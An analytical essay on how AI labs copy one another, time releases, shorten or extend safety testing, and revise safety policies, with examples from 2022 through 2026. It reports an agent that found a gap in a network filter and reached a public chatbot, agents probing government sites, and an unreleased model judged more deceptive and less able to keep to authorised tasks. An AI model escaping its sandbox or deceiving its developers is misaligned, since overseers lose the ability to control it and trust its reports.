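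Expectations of AI have been too low in some areas and too high in others. Experts outside the labs mostly underestimated its progress at mathematics and programming, and even enthusiasts underestimated lab revenue in 2025. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and companies that bought AI hoping for a quick rise in profit were more likely than not to be disappointed. For investors, the more important forecast is how much labs and hyperscalers will earn after paying for chips and electricity. During the railway mania, passenger numbers exceeded estimates but revenue did not. AI revenue has exceeded estimates, but the 2024 survey did not ask about costs, so even a correct forecast on its revenue question would not show whether the investment will be profitable.

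## Copied strategies, release timing and safety testing

Forecasts affect safety only if labs act on them. Release dates, safety policies and employees' accounts show what labs did, and sometimes why. A lab that says it must keep up with a rival is describing a strategic response. Herding is harder to show because there must be evidence that the lab set aside its own belief about AI and adopted the rival's.

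### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. In 2021 the company presented a chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it widely. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had led Google's managers to declare a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out.

ChatGPT showed that people would use a chatbot that often made mistakes. Google can't have learned much from it about whether chatbots worked, since it already had one. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that December that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC. Once ChatGPT was popular, a flawed chatbot from Google would not be the only one. That is a little like reputational herding, but the threat to Google's search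 business is a simpler explanation for the company's hurry. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard.

In January 2023 The New York Times described a Google presentation with plans to "recalibrate" the risk the company would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster approval by the staff who check that products are fair and ethical. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's release led a company to plan shorter safety reviews, although the newspaper did not report how much shorter they would be. Bard then gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its own advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

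Anthropic had also held back a chatbot, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. After ChatGPT, releasing Claude would give rivals less reason to speed up because it was no longer far ahead of other models, though Anthropic's opinion of the technology had not changed.

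### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning, a skill it learned through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and kept most of the method secret. But it published a chart on which o1's accuracy in mathematics rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. Other labs soon announced reasoning models of their own:

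| Developer | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Some of this was surely imitation. Once a lab knows that a method works, it can justify spending months working out the details. But ten weeks is a short time to plan, train and release a new kind of model, so DeepSeek and Alibaba had probably started earlier. The idea was also not new, since Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out the steps.

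An information cascade probably does not explain the spread of reasoning models, because labs could test the method on their own small models. Most labs seem to have learned from the same public result and then confirmed it themselves. They would also have had a competitive reason to follow, since customers with hard problems could now go to OpenAI.

The copies differed from the original. OpenAI sold o1 as a separate model, whereas Anthropic built quick answers and long reasoning into one model and let users read the reasoning. OpenAI also imitated a competitor. Google launched a research assistant called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI launched one with the same name in February 2025.

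### Whether AI research has become narrower

If labs copy one another over many years, they may explore a narrower range of ideas. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, first circulated in 2020, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tested this on a large online archive of papers. They used a statistical model to sort the papers by topic and measured how varied the topics were. They found that variety had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving private companies was less varied than academic research and more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, and did less work on other approaches, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses such as health care.

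Researchers can converge on one method without copying anyone's opinion of it. Deep learning became practical partly because the video game industry had developed fast graphics chips. Its success then attracted money for more data and better computers, which made it an easier choice for later researchers. Someone who preferred another method might still choose deep learning because the tools and jobs were already available.

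Klinger and colleagues also describe two models in which payoffs alone narrow a field of research. In one, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers neglect a promising alternative because whoever keeps working on it receives only part of the benefit. Everyone gains from having a replacement if the main method later disappoints. In the other, firms race along the lines of research that pay soonest and neglect those that would pay more later.

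Published papers are an imperfect record of what labs are trying, especially as leading labs keep more of their work secret. Stagnation is also a weaker finding than decline. Later work suggests that companies have gained still more influence over the field's direction. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Mistaken beliefs may also play a role, since researchers in the survey by Michael and colleagues greatly overestimated how many of their peers had faith in scaling.

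Some prominent researchers have chosen different strategies from the major labs. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, because he doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors who only copied other investors would hardly have funded either plan, though the founders' fame must have helped.

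### Misjudging a rival's method

A lab can try to copy a competitor and get the competitor's strategy wrong. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outsiders' estimates of training compute had usually been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and a reader's comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest ones may well have used more.

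A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The rest of the year could go to experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

A competitor that believed the inflated estimates would have overestimated how many chips it needed to match Claude, and would have been copying a strategy that Anthropic never followed. It is unknown whether any lab made this mistake. Researchers often move between the big labs and take a rough idea of costs with them, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less likely to have believed the public numbers than investors and hyperscalers are.

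Lawmakers who also overestimate how much computing a powerful model needs may unintentionally exempt powerful models from safety tests. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and McCandlish said relying on this number alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change might affect it more than most of them.

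### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it gave people to test its models for dangerous abilities. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

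Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* carried the same story, but all of these articles depend on one investigation and the people it interviewed. Those people had first-hand knowledge, so the report is still good evidence that the testing periods shrank, but it is weaker evidence of why. The coverage attributes the cut to pressure from Google, Meta and xAI, which would make it a strategic response. None of it suggests that OpenAI had come to share a rival's view that the models were safe.

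OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Another dispute concerned tests on checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model still in development. A former employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and release a different version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

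Part of the difference in testing time may be harmless, because GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance and a modest update needs less testing. But the changes from frequent updates add up. A lab that released six models a year and tested each for a week would spend six weeks on testing, less than a quarter of the time GPT-4 received. Automated tests would have to do more than four times as much per week to make up for it.

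#### The time between releases

Labs don't routinely publish how long they tested each model, but their release dates are public. The table lists the models that were at the top of Anthropic's range when they came out.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 124 |
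| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |

The average gap between Anthropic's model releases fell from 119 days for the first three intervals to 69 days for the other five. Anthropic could have kept its testing periods the same by testing several models at once, but outside researchers had about seven weeks less to study each model before a better one replaced it. Each model may also have differed less from the one before, in which case it needed less study.

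Rival labs sometimes release leading models close together, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did between 12 and 24 November 2025. Close releases would often happen by chance, even if labs weren't matching each other's timing. If each lab releases a model every ten weeks, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of two rivals releases something within a week of a given launch is about 36%.

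In early December, after Google's Gemini 3 had done well, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to put off other projects and improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. The memo is clear evidence that a competitor's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show that anyone shortened a safety test.

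More time would not solve every problem with testing, because running a test for longer won't help much if it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's own safety report, agreed that the company was right to release that model, but warned that the process for deciding "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next generation.

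### Safety policies that mention competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous ability. One clause deals with the possibility that another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements, but only if

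- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If criminals can already get instructions for a certain cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking those instructions in ChatGPT prevents few attacks. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is better than the rival's, because attackers would then have a reason to switch to it.

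Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. If OpenAI met the other conditions, the last one would let it weaken its safeguards until they stopped just over 60%. A rival with the same clause could not then use OpenAI's change to justify going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI's new level. The clause alone would therefore not cause labs to keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but the least careful lab's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

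OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders could see it. But under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review safeguards, is also supposed to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" in its ordinary decisions. A competitor's release could therefore affect a decision even if nobody invoked the clause, and outsiders might miss it.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle those problems through other policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports of shorter safety reviews. The timing made the clause look worse, but it does not show that the same pressure produced both the clause and the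 shorter reviews.

#### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a promise that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023: to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that rivals would adopt similar promises and that governments would turn them into law, but neither had happened to the extent it wanted.

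Kaplan's explanation is the plainest description of a strategic response by any of the labs. He said, in effect, that competitors' behaviour had made stopping less useful, not that it had persuaded Anthropic that AI was less dangerous. An AI company has a financial interest in reaching that conclusion, so outsiders should not take the explanation entirely on trust. Still, the models of AI races predict that sincerely worried firms would behave this way.

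Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The second promise depends on Anthropic knowing that it leads. If two labs are close and each believes the other is ahead, a promise like this would slow neither of them, no matter how dangerous they think the technology is.

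Under binding rules, labs would not have to guess what their rivals will do. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory tests by outside experts for models above a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. A lab that supports such a law while relaxing its own promises may still be consistent, because it may be willing to accept restrictions only if they also bind its rivals.

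#### When disagreement is dangerous

Correlated beliefs can make the release of a dangerous model less likely. Suppose five labs each judge whether a dangerous type of model is safe to release, and each wrongly approves it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they all rely on the same evidence and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. But when they do make a mistake, all five labs release the model at the same time.

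*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists racing for market share, overconfidence and the winner's curse among the forces that distort frontier labs' decisions. The winner's curse is the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and pay too much. Similarly, the first lab to release a risky model may be the one that most underestimated the danger. Its rivals may then release their own models to protect their market share, even if their own tests gave them reason not to.

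### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, so rivalry does not always keep labs from stopping.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed the pauses mainly to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then required stronger isolation for experiments and more monitoring of its models. The company estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and said that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

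On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in a network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. This was the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

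None of the four explanations for similar behaviour fits these pauses well. OpenAI was reacting to what its own models had done, and it did not wait for a rival to stop. The September pause came soon after the joint call for a slower pace, so concern for OpenAI's reputation may have made the decision easier. But OpenAI had just lost control of an agent and would have had a strong reason to stop anyway.

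The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the first pause. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the pause delayed that launch without knowing the original schedule. The two pauses show that a lab will give up some speed after a serious incident, which is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a competitor overtake it.

#### The model OpenAI did not release

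A lab gives up more by cancelling a finished model than by pausing for a few days. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) described reports that the company scrapped the launch after internal researchers raised safety concerns. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

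Competition from Google and Anthropic, which were both selling strong alternatives, did not prevent that decision. It may even have contributed a little, because a business customer has no use for an agent that lies about its work. Commercial pressure can favor safety when customers would notice the fault, but it is more likely to conflict with safety over rare catastrophic risks, which most customers will never see. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the cancellation left OpenAI without a new leading model for a matter of weeks.

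OpenAI has since made some of these checks permanent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI did not say by how many days, and it benefits from appearing careful, but the statement conflicts with the claim that time for safety testing only ever shrinks.

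#### Other reasons for delay

Governments can also delay a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). That April, Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

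Some delays have nothing to do with safety. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. If the company had also postponed a model that week, outsiders could easily have mistaken a computing shortage for caution.

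#### Why labs want limits that bind everyone

Insiders' accounts from September explain why voluntary restraint remained limited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which quotes both, describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries, saying that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

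What these people expect their rivals to do may affect their decision to race more than further evidence of danger would, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Shared optimism about AI's dangers does not explain why they are racing.

In November Pachocki proposed a way to change those expectations. He published a curve of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab could promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal did not set the exact limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a related company post, reports OpenAI's view that a lab holding back alone can lose ground and that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

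Kaplan answered about two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's curve, saying he was "responding in kind". Anthropic was openly copying another lab, and the exchange gave both labs more information about the race. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, RL, where models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore respect a limit on loss and still move quickly by putting more effort into RL.

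Anthropic's charts also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best one on sale. The charts don't show whether Anthropic was testing these models or using them for research. Releasing models later gives the public more protection from them. But if a lab's researchers are already using those models to build the next ones, the release dates will make the race look slower than it is.
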